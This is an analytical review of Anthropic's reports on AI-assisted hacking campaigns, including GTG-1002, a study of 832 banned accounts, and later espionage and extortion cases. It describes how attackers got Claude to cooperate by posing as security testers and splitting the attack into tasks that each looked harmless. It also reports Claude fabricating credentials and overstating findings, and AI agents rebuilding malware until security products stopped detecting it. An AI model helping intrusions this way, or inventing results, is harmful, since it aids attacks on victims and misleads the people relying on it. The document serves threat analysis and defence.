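Other accounts of the campaign often made stronger claims than Anthropic did. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) described a "fully automated cyberattack". Rob T. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, written for the SANS training institute, said there were about 30 American targets. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by saying that Anthropic had claimed at least 30 breaches. Anthropic made none of these claims, and Jacob Klein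 of its Threat Intelligence team told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

### How the work was divided

The group first built a program, which Anthropic calls a framework, that divided each attack into small jobs, gave them to several copies of Claude, and used the results to choose the next job. Claude used ordinary hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting a language model to other software.

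The operators also had to get Claude to cooperate, so they told it they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing a client's defences, much as the extortionist GTG-2002 had. They gave Claude tasks that each looked harmless by themselves, without showing it the whole plan. Anthropic says the group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection, but does not say how long that took.

The report divides the campaign into six phases.

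| Phase | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Very little | Which organisation to attack |
| Scouting | Mapped the target's systems, often for several targets at once | Whether the findings justified going further |
| Breaking in | Looked for weaknesses and prepared a way to use one | Whether to use it |
| Spreading | Collected passwords and worked out what they opened | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
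| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take and keep |
| Keeping records | Wrote up the whole attack | Apparently, whether to pass the access to other teams |

In its announcement, Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Describing these decisions to the *Wall Street Journal*, Klein said the operators would tell Claude to continue or stop, or would say, "Oh, that doesn’t look right, Claude, are you sure?" (quoted in Technology Magazine, 2026).

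### 80 to 90% of what?

Anthropic was inconsistent about what the percentage measures. The full report describes it as Claude's share of "tactical operations" or "all tactical work", while the announcement describes it as Claude's share of "the campaign". The report also puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort". These descriptions can't all be exact, because a campaign includes choosing whom to spy on and building the framework, which are hardly tactical work.

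Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity, but gave no counts or formula. In the report's example of a break-in, Claude works for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the example of searching a database, Claude works for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, Claude's share of the time is about 95% in both cases, which is higher than Anthropic's estimate. Either the operators did more than the examples show, or Anthropic measured something other than time.

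Claude's share of a campaign depends heavily on how it is measured. If a hypothetical attack on one organisation took 1,000 commands and Claude issued 900 of them, its share of the commands would be 90%.

Claude made three of the eight decisions that shaped the attack, or 38%. The operator chose the target, approved the break-in, approved the use of stolen passwords, selected the data to take, and gave another team access. Claude chose which weakness to try, decided where to test the passwords, and judged which files looked valuable.

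Claude's share of the work can also be measured in hours, and it then depends on whether the time spent building the framework is included. Suppose the group attacks 30 organisations, and each attack takes ten hours of Claude's time and one hour of an operator's. Claude would do 91% of the work during the attacks. If people had spent 300 hours building the framework beforehand, Claude's share of the whole project would be 48%.

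| What is counted | Claude | People | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands in one attack | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Decisions in one attack | 3 | 5 | 38% |
| Hours spent on 30 attacks | 300 | 30 | 91% |
| The same hours, plus building the framework | 300 | 330 | 48% |

The real figures are unknown, but the framework took a lot of human work. Klein told CyberScoop that it was "the hardest part of this entire system". He confirmed that Claude did not move from scouting to the next step until a person had reviewed its findings.

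Claude's share of the commands is a rough measure of how much labour the attackers saved, and therefore of how many more targets they could take on. It doesn't measure how well Claude could have managed without them. Anthropic's phrase "without substantial human intervention" suggests that Claude needed little help, but the evidence Anthropic gives is mostly about labour saved.

### Claude's false results

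Anthropic admitted in the report that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that Claude "didn’t always work perfectly" and had occasionally invented credentials, but did not mention that it often exaggerated.

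These errors make the percentage even harder to interpret. If Claude invents a password and then runs fifty commands trying to use it, those commands increase its share of the activity but contribute nothing to the attack. A less reliable model could therefore appear to do more of the work.

They are also hard to reconcile with the short review times, because an operator would struggle to validate four hours of unreliable work in ten minutes. Perhaps the report's examples come from attacks that went unusually well, or the operators only checked what they needed for the next decision. Mike Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, raised the same tension between autonomy and checking in SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, a commentary written within a day of the report's publication.

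### The corrections

In its first announcement, Anthropic said Claude had made "thousands of requests per second". The next day it changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The original figure was probably several hundred times too high. The full report had the lower rate from the start, although its summary still called the request rates "physically impossible".

By then the error had spread. CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks* quotes the original sentence, and Bell used the figure to ask how the group could have paid for so many requests. Technology Magazine still printed the figure in January 2026.

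The corrected rate is also weaker evidence of autonomy. Anthropic wrote in the full report that the pace "proves the use of an autonomous model". No person can type several requests a second, but a simple script can send them. Thirty copies of Claude that each made one request every ten seconds would produce three per second. The pace therefore shows the group had automated its work, but not how many of the choices it had left to Claude. Anthropic's other argument, which is somewhat better, is that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out. This suggests it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person.

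Anthropic's wording on attribution also varied. In the announcement, Anthropic said it had assessed with high confidence that the group was Chinese state-sponsored. The first version of the full report said without qualification that "a Chinese state-sponsored group" had conducted the operation. On 26 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) repeated the firmer wording in a letter inviting Anthropic to testify. By September 2026, Anthropic was referring to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign".

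"Suspected" is weaker than "high confidence", but Anthropic did not say whether its view had changed or it had just chosen a more cautious word.

### The missing indicators

Kevin Beaumont, the British researcher who had also called the August report odd, objected that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there’s nothing in the report," he wrote on LinkedIn, according to CyberScoop. A consultant called Kostas T described the report as "90% Flex 10% Value".

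The Stack quotes a longer complaint by an offensive security specialist who goes by djnn. According to djnn, a report like this should help other organisations discover whether the same attackers are in their networks, and would normally include web domains, file fingerprints, the attackers' tools and the numbered techniques from MITRE ATT&CK. The Stack noted that the security company Volexity had published such details a month earlier, in a report on another group with suspected links to China that seemed to use language models.

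Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others with whom it has agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. His reply answers the suspicion that Anthropic had no indicators, but it doesn't help companies outside these agreements that want to search their own records.

Anthropic may have had less to publish than Volexity. The group mostly used common open-source tools, and thousands of legitimate testers use the same tools, so their fingerprints are a poor way to find one attacker. But network addresses would still have been useful, and Anthropic included addresses and domains for some other groups in its September 2026 report.

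Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. But she said defenders still did not know where Claude had failed, how often people had intervened, or which tasks AI had really accelerated. She asked for specifics such as prompts and code samples. These would have helped settle the argument about autonomy, though a full set might also have helped someone copy the method.

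In June 2026, Guru and colleagues reported that GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, and that it ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system designed for security testing. MITRE now has its own entry for the campaign, with more than twenty techniques. The entry makes the campaign easier to compare with others, but it is based on Anthropic's own publications, so it isn't independent confirmation.

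### The case against China

The report gives no basis for its attribution. Bell noted this, as did *AI-enabled intrusions* (2025), The Strategist's collection of comments by experts at an Australian security institute. China has denied involvement, according to The Express Tribune.

Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons for linking the campaign to the Chinese state. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and seemed not to work on a Chinese holiday. Klein said he could not disclose all the evidence.

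The overlap in infrastructure could be strong evidence, since reused servers can link two operations directly, but outsiders can't judge it without the details. The working hours and the holiday suggest people with office jobs in China, but they don't show who the employer was, since a private contractor's staff would keep similar hours. Many governments and some criminals would be interested in the same kinds of targets.

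Other critics wondered why Chinese state hackers would use Claude. The Grugq, a well-known pseudonymous security researcher, asked why they needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group wanting secrecy would probably build its own tools, because an American AI company was likely to detect the group's activity. She suggested that the hackers may have wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington.

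A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the work and the group was willing to lose some accounts. This would not have been unusual. Anthropic's August report had described a Chinese actor who used Claude against Vietnamese targets for nine months, and The Stack mentions that OpenAI had reported suspected China-linked hackers using its models.

Saade was right that a more careful group would avoid commercial services. Morris, in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*, summarises a September 2026 Google report that found China-linked hackers installing open-source models on cloud networks they had broken into. No AI company can monitor or ban hackers who run models this way. AI companies will therefore probably see a shrinking share of such campaigns, though the finding doesn't make Anthropic's attribution any more or less likely.

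No public evidence contradicts the attribution, but the public statements that repeat it, including the House letter, trace back to Anthropic. MITRE more cautiously calls the group a "likely China nexus" actor, which does not necessarily mean that the state sponsored it.

### Old tools and few successes

Beaumont also objected that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that many researchers compared the use of AI to Metasploit, a decades-old hacking toolkit that, in their view, did not make attacks much more severe.

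Anthropic had itself said that the tools were ordinary, and argued that this made the case more worrying because other groups could assemble the same parts. Uren (2025) answered the critics similarly in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, writing that the innovation was the framework rather than any tool, and that the campaign looked like a research project on how to use AI for spying. Open-source tools would be expected in such a project.

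Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed. He told Live Science, in *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, that the attacks themselves were "trivial and not scary", but that it was scary that AI directed so much of the sequence. Jason Healey, one of the experts in The Strategist, said that a start-up that automated as much defensive work would be worth $5 billion.

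Beaumont was right about the techniques. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that none of the operations in its new report depended on an entirely novel technique. But his point about existing detections is less reassuring now, because one of those operations, by the Russian-speaking group GTG-20006, used AI agents to rewrite its malware whenever a security product detected it.

The low success rate is harder to interpret. Bell estimated it at 10 to 17%, taking "handful" to mean three to five of the 30 targets. He thought either the defences might have worked or the AI approach might have serious limits. Ars Technica asked whether the attackers would have succeeded more often with more human involvement.

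People working without AI might have had a higher success rate, but the number of people needed also matters. Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people. If ten people without AI had broken into eight of the 30 organisations, and one operator with Claude had broken into four, the operator would have had half as many successes but five times as many per person (leaving aside the work of building the framework). Healey made this argument without numbers. AI may never get into the best-defended networks by itself, but it makes a state's weaker teams more productive and frees the elite ones for the hard targets.

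Nobody outside Anthropic can do the real calculation, because it requires knowing the number of operators, the cost and the value of what they stole. Guru and colleagues wrote in June that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The November report didn't use the term "critical infrastructure", and neither publication gives an exact number of victims.

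### Doubts that Claude could do it

The most basic objection was that Claude wasn't reliable enough. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could make the models "jump through hoops that nobody else can". He asked why the models "give these attackers what they want 90% of the time" when everyone else gets flattery, refusals and hallucinations.

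Anthropic's percentage was an estimate of how much of the work Claude did, but Tentler seems to have read it as a success rate. Anthropic itself reported that the attackers also got many hallucinations from Claude.

Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne expressed the doubt more cautiously in the university's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. He thought Claude Code should be able to carry out many common parts of an intrusion because they resemble programming, but he was wary of any suggestion that the attackers had made Claude Code more reliable than it usually is.

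The framework probably explains much of the difference. It gave Claude small, well-defined jobs and suitable tools, and people reviewed the results. Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon had found the same pattern months earlier, when Claude failed to attack a simulated network on its own but succeeded with purpose-built tools. According to CyberScoop, researchers at New York University had built a similar framework around a version of ChatGPT and used it in tests to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

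Two academics interviewed by Live Science accepted most of the account but doubted the degree of autonomy. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details believable but probably overstated. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen called the operation "a hybrid model" under human direction, found the 90% figure hard to accept, and said that existing scripts could be similarly efficient.

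"Hybrid" is a fair description, and close to Klein's own. The comparison with scripts looks weaker after another year. A script follows steps written in advance, so it tends to fail in unfamiliar systems. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described criminals who often did not understand the networks they had entered and left Claude to find the valuable data. The AI Security Institute's tests have since confirmed that newer Claude models can complete many consecutive steps of an attack on a simulated company. These results make the November account much easier to believe, though they don't show what an older model did in September 2025.

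The critics' doubts about the percentage itself have held up better, because Anthropic has not published the counts behind it. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100 on a new scale of AI-related risk, but that score is also Anthropic's own judgement, and it partly reflects the group's intentions and the harm the group could do.

### Whether the method spread

In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that the operating model it had documented in November 2025 had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". If true, this would be evidence against the view that the case was a curiosity or a publicity stunt.

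Anthropic selected its most notable cases, and they include at least one state-linked group, one set of criminals and one political activist who used AI agents in their attacks. These cases show that some attackers of each type used AI agents, but not that most did. In Guru and colleagues' sample of accounts banned up to March 2026, only 54 of 832 had used AI to move from one system to another inside a network.

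The "operating model" also covers widely varying degrees of autonomy. In some of the new cases, agents worked for hours or days with minimal supervision, while in the Russian-speaking group's operation a person made each decision about whom to target. Anthropic found that people generally still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them, and that a human had directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions. This division of labour was much the same as in November, which supports both Anthropic's claim that the method was important and the critics' claim that it was not very autonomous.

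Some attackers no longer have to build their own framework, which Klein called the hardest part. Several groups used public frameworks such as PentAGI, which provide much of what GTG-1002 had to build for itself. Others still built their own.

Uren predicted that AI would appeal mainly to attackers who want many victims and don't mind mistakes, and would be too error-prone for spies with a few important targets. The Russian-speaking group doesn't fit this prediction very well, because it used AI at every stage even though its main targets were Ukrainian officials, diplomats and drone manufacturers.

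All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, so it can't independently confirm the November report. Google separately reported that China-linked hackers had moved from asking AI for advice to using agents that automate large parts of an intrusion, and that they could complete some campaigns in less than six hours. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Use AI to Automate and Conceal Cyberattacks* (2026) lists North American academic, medical and military organisations among the targets. Google was describing other operations a year later, so its report can't verify GTG-1002's victims, its sponsor or Claude's share of the work. It does show that a second company, using its own data, has seen Chinese hackers working much as Anthropic described.

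## A count of 832 accounts banned for hacking

The June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It comes close to being a count, unlike Anthropic's threat reports, which describe selected cases.

The accounts are still not a random sample. Anthropic banned other accounts for hacking in the same period, and chose these because it knew enough about what their users had done.

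### From banned account to risk score

Anthropic found the accounts through its automated safeguards and its Threat Intelligence team's investigations. It summarized each account's activity and matched the methods in the summary to version 18 of the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which groups techniques under 14 tactics, or aims, such as getting into a network or stealing data. For example, a request for Claude to disguise a malicious file would count under T1027, "Obfuscated Files or Information". The matching produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 tactics.

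Anthropic then scored each account from 0 to 100 on a new scale, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), by adding three parts.

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Intent, technical skill, intelligence about the actor, and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model could help with the harm, and which product the person used |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences, as judged by classifiers and investigators |

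Claude graded the person's technical skill based on their prompts and use of tools. Anthropic doesn't say whether people or a model wrote the summaries and matched them to the catalogue.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, because they didn't want to overlook someone who had built working malware with Claude but had no known victim. If that person scored 30, 30 and 0, the total would be 60 instead of 0. The drawback is that ARiES measures how concerned Anthropic thinks defenders should be, and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

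### What people used Claude for

Most account holders wanted help preparing an attack. Claude helped 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3%) develop malware, and 574 (69%) fell under the wider ATT&CK category of building attack capabilities. Anthropic's examples of that category include code that hides inside another program, automated account management, and ways to stop websites recognising a browser. The last two sound more like running bots than breaking into networks.

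| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences in any way | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code in a legitimate process | 30.3% |
| Moving between systems inside a network | 6.5% |

The later stages of an attack were much rarer. Gaining higher privileges, moving between systems, sending data out and causing damage together made up only 8.7% of all observations. Attacks on cloud services and on the login systems of Windows networks were also uncommon, though both are common in real intrusions. Attackers may have done this work by hand or with other tools, or many of the people behind the 832 accounts may never have got into anyone's network, but records of what people asked Claude can't show which.

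Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of security incidents, used an earlier version of the data, covering 793 accounts over 11 months. To test whether AI was helping attackers do anything unusual, Verizon counted how many malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue already used each technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly automating methods defenders already know how to detect. It acknowledged that the test could not identify an entirely new method, because every observation had to fit an existing ATT&CK category.

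Verizon also compared the accounts with its own data on breaches. Phishing made up 44% of the methods of breaking in that people sought help with, but its share of the breaches has barely changed in years. Verizon suggested that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations, though it can't measure fraud against individuals.

Exploiting software flaws made up another 32%, and this did become more common in real breaches. Attackers got in this way in 31% of them, up from 20% a year earlier. AI may have contributed, but Verizon and Anthropic both anonymise their data, so readers can't link any breach to a banned account.

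### What set the riskiest accounts apart

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques someone used was about as poor a guide. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20.

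The link with skill may be stronger than it looks. Claude judged people's skill by what they typed, so an expert who delegates everything can look like a beginner. Random mistakes in the grades would weaken any correlation. Guru and colleagues showed that removing skill from the score hardly changes the ranking of the accounts, but this doesn't show that the grades were accurate. The researchers report no comparison with human graders.

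The stage of the attack at which people used Claude was a better guide to risk. The 54 accounts that used it to move between systems had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique predicted risk as well. Extracting stored passwords was also three to five times more common among the riskiest accounts than in the whole group. But Anthropic says its scoring gives such techniques the most weight, so the scoring method may have produced part of this pattern.

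Guru and colleagues also drew a bolder conclusion, that the most dangerous attackers stand out for their orchestration, meaning they use a framework to run many steps in a row with little human input. The main evidence is that GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more.

The other accounts don't really provide a test of this conclusion, because Anthropic recorded their behaviour using ATT&CK categories, none of which covered orchestration. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests mostly on a case that Anthropic had already studied in detail.

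### What ATT&CK leaves out

ATT&CK classifies what an attacker does, but not whether a person or a machine decided to do it. In MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, for example, Claude Code searches a victim's database for powerful accounts. MITRE files this under T1087, Account Discovery, as it would if a person had typed the query.

Guru and colleagues want new categories that cut across the existing ones. These would cover AI that runs a whole chain of steps, selects targets, or changes course when it finds something unexpected. They would help defenders compare cases, because GTG-1002 looks similar to dozens of medium-risk accounts when judged only by a list of techniques.

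Anthropic said it was discussing this with MITRE. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 19 of its catalogue came out in April, five weeks before the study, and split defence evasion, the largest category in Anthropic's results, into two tactics. In October, MITRE added "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. It doesn't list Anthropic among the contributors to that release, so the effect of the talks is unclear.

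Anthropic also expanded its classifiers and its probes, which read a model's internal activity, to detect the techniques most associated with high scores. It is developing ways to spot long autonomous operations and attacks that connect Claude to hacking tools. Its most capable models now block some requests as they arrive, such as those for ransomware or mass data theft, and defenders can apply for access to dual-use help. Guru and colleagues give no figures on how well these measures work.

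### Did misuse become more serious?

The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Account discovery rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while building attack tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that attackers are using AI more inside networks they have already entered. The median account used 16 techniques in each half.

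Almost all the accounts rated "medium or higher" were rated medium. Verizon reported that less than 1% of the 793 accounts, or seven at most, were rated high or critical, so nearly all of the increase must be a shift from low to medium. The share of accounts rated above low rose from about a third to just over half between the two halves of the period. The threshold between low and medium is therefore close to the middle of the group, and a small rise in typical scores could move many accounts across it.

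Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. It could in principle explain the whole increase. Suppose that in each half of the year 1,200 accounts misuse Claude for hacking, 400 of them at medium risk or higher. At first, Anthropic catches 15% of the accounts at every risk level. It then improves its detectors, mostly for the serious cases, and catches 20% of the low-risk accounts and 50% of the others.

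| | Accounts misusing Claude in each half | Caught in first half | Caught in second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 800 | 120 | 160 |
| Medium risk or higher | 400 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 1,200 | 180 | 360 |
| Share at medium or higher | 33% | 33% | 56% |

The number of banned accounts doubles and the share at medium or higher rises from 33% to 56%, as in the study, even though misuse hasn't changed. If detection had improved equally for both groups, to 30%, the count would still have doubled but the share would have stayed at 33%.

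The detection rates are invented, but uneven improvement is realistic. After the GTG-2002 extortion campaign in mid-2025, Anthropic began building a classifier for that type of attack. Verizon also says that Anthropic's risk rating depends partly on how many times its detectors flagged an account. If so, adding detectors could raise a user's rating even if their behaviour stayed the same.

Misuse probably did become somewhat more serious, because Claude became much better at hacking during the year and attackers had more reason to use it. The study can't show how much of the increase this explains. Anthropic could estimate this better by running the same detectors on activity from both halves, if it still has the records. Any repeat of the study will have a similar problem, since Anthropic has now tuned its detectors to find high-scoring techniques and will probably catch more of them even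 if attackers don't change what they do.

Guru and colleagues also say that the number of people using AI for hacking is growing, but their evidence is the rising share of riskier accounts, which could rise even if the number of people did not. Anthropic's totals for all bans don't help much either. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 for the first half of 2025, Anthropic later reported 1.45 million for the second half, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The totals include bans for breaking other rules, such as using Claude from an unsupported region. It is hard to believe that misuse grew more than sixteenfold in a year, so much of the increase presumably reflects enforcement or a larger customer base.

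### Missing attackers and mistaken bans

Nobody knows how many attackers Anthropic missed. The study also uses "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, but one person can have several accounts. The Bangladeshi propagandist in Anthropic's September report used 29, so the 832 accounts could belong to considerably fewer people.

Some of the accounts may also have belonged to innocent people, such as professional security testers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans of all kinds and reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. The share of all bans that were mistaken could be much lower or higher, since most banned users didn't appeal and those with a good case were probably more likely to. Anthropic also examined the 832 accounts more closely than it could examine millions of others. But the study gives no error rate and doesn't report whether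 any of the 832 bans were reversed on appeal.

### How others read the study

Some summaries of the research misreported its numbers. Verizon found that the median person sought help with about 15 techniques, but it says on its web page for the report that AI is now bolstering 15 techniques, as if that were the total. TechTarget made the same mistake.

The Help Net Security headline *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* overstates the evidence. The study shows that people with little apparent skill asked Claude for help with many techniques, including some advanced ones. It doesn't show how often their attacks worked, or what they could have done without Claude.

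The law firm Mishcon de Reya largely accepted Anthropic's conclusions in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), and advised companies to stop assuming that unskilled attackers pose little risk. It also noted that Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, so the data probably understates what the most capable attackers do. Its reading of the phishing figures is less convincing. The firm took the 8.6% fall as a sign that attackers had moved on, but Verizon found in nearly the same data that phishing was still the most common method of getting in.

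Mishcon de Reya also tested the safeguards on Anthropic's later Fable model and found them so broad that they interrupted security professionals' routine work. A count of banned accounts doesn't measure this drawback of stricter detection.

Other research gives some support to Verizon's more cautious reading. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that studies released around the Black Hat security conference in August also found AI making attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the usual methods. But organisations that can't afford good security already struggle with simple attacks, and Verizon warned that automating these attacks could leave those organisations even further behind.

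## Hacking and surveillance cases in the September 2026 report

The Threat Intelligence team's next report came out on 10 September 2026 and covers operations the team stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It is 154 pages long, according to Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026). The report covers seven areas of harm, with 37 pages on hacking, 30 on surveillance and only four on fraud. Anthropic chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones, so these page counts don't show how common each kind of misuse is.

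Every hacking and surveillance case involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models and pointed to their safeguards. Axios concluded that governments did not need the strongest models to expand their surveillance.

### Russian-linked spies who kept rebuilding their malware

GTG-20006 spied mainly on Ukraine's government, armed forces and diplomats, and on companies that make military drones. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted in its planning, scouting or live attacks. The count is rough, since Anthropic also says the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes the campaign as having "hit" more than 20 organisations, which implies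 that all of them were victims.

In the confirmed thefts, the group took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system, which it spent several days reverse-engineering. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

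GTG-20006 used AI at every stage, from building target lists to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its most unusual use of AI was to maintain malware. Attackers normally have to spend time changing a malicious program once security products start to detect it. The group had AI agents check whether products detected its programs, rebuild any that were detected, and repeat this until none were.

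Anthropic argued that this shifts the burden back onto defenders, "at least in theory". It gave no figures for how often the agents rebuilt a program or how long the new version went unnoticed. The warning applies mostly to products that recognise known files. A defender who watches for suspicious behaviour, such as someone copying a whole mailbox, should have a better chance of detecting the attack.

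People chose each target and revised the agents' standing instructions, but some scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied victims' cloud files without anyone taking part.

### What Microsoft and others saw in hotels

The group also attacked hotel guests, the part of the case with the best outside evidence. In July, more than six weeks before Anthropic's report, *Hackers Hijack Hotel Wi-Fi to Steal Microsoft 365 Credentials* (Paganini, 2026) summarised research by the security company ReliaQuest, which had found attackers taking control of Wi-Fi at hotels and conference centres and sending guests to fake Microsoft login pages.

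Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) followed on 31 July and attributed the attacks to Storm-2945, which Microsoft considers part of Midnight Blizzard, the group that the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft based this on similarities to an earlier Midnight Blizzard unit in phishing style, methods of taking email, approaches through messaging apps, and choice of victims. This attribution is firmer than Anthropic's "consistent with public reporting", and Microsoft explained its reasons better.

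The two companies' accounts are consistent. Microsoft did not yet know how the attackers had got into the hotel networks, but it suspected a shared service because several sites had similar equipment. Anthropic reported that GTG-20006 had broken into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. Anthropic also listed a malicious program called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft described a control panel that the attackers had disguised as "CloudSync Console".

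Microsoft wrote that AI supported "a significant portion of these operations". One clue was a malicious script whose comments were so consistent and descriptive that an AI model might have helped write it. But Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so its view of AI's role may rest partly on what Anthropic told it. Microsoft's findings concern the hotel attacks and related phishing, and don't confirm the thefts from the drone companies or the North African agency.

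The Russian Embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. Anthropic banned several clusters of accounts that it suspected belonged to the group's affiliates. The clusters used different tools, but Anthropic connected them through their similar methods and aims. The published evidence is fairly weak, because many criminals steal passwords, copy customer data and demand money. Anthropic did not say how confident it was.

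One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and had software search them for access keys that developers had left inside. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers. That affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which can open an account without a password, from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work. The thieves took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

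Some of the other figures describe what the thieves could reach rather than what they took. At an airline, they got into systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also claimed they could control the car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic doesn't say that it verified this claim.

The operators usually gave Claude a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password gave access to, and let it work out the steps. People decided how to make money from the results. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted.

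The thieves also stole their victims' keys to Claude and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim then pays for the attacker's use of Claude and looks to Anthropic like the attacker. Banning accounts works less well here because the account belongs to a legitimate customer.

### The group in Changsha

GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, in southern China. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates studying computing and communications at a university in the same province. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. CyberScoop said the two undergraduates ran the operation, but Anthropic said only that they were among its operators.

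The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took student data from an education company, entered a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

The group's main project was a search for zero-days, flaws that a product's maker doesn't yet know about. Claude examined the software inside security products, proposed flaws, wrote attacks on them and tested the attacks on copies of the products in the group's own laboratory. One workflow produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several in a major security product, but the rest may not be real vulnerabilities, since most of those that Anthropic's own scanner reported to curl were not.

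A separate set of 13 agents collected public military and government documents on a schedule, without supervision. People mainly developed the system, read its output, and took part in the break-ins.

Anthropic calls this a "sustained espionage operation" but does not claim that a government ordered it. The documents the agents collected would interest a state, and the group scouted foreign government networks. But Anthropic says the group's hands-on break-ins were all against victims in China, which is unusual for state spies. The published evidence doesn't settle who the members were, and they could have been contractors, students building a reputation, or people who hoped to sell what they found.

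### Does sophistication still identify an attacker?

Anthropic's central claim about these cases is that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". CyberScoop explains that investigators have long associated sophisticated operations with states and crude ones with amateurs or petty criminals. Anthropic had already argued in June that orchestration matters more than skill.

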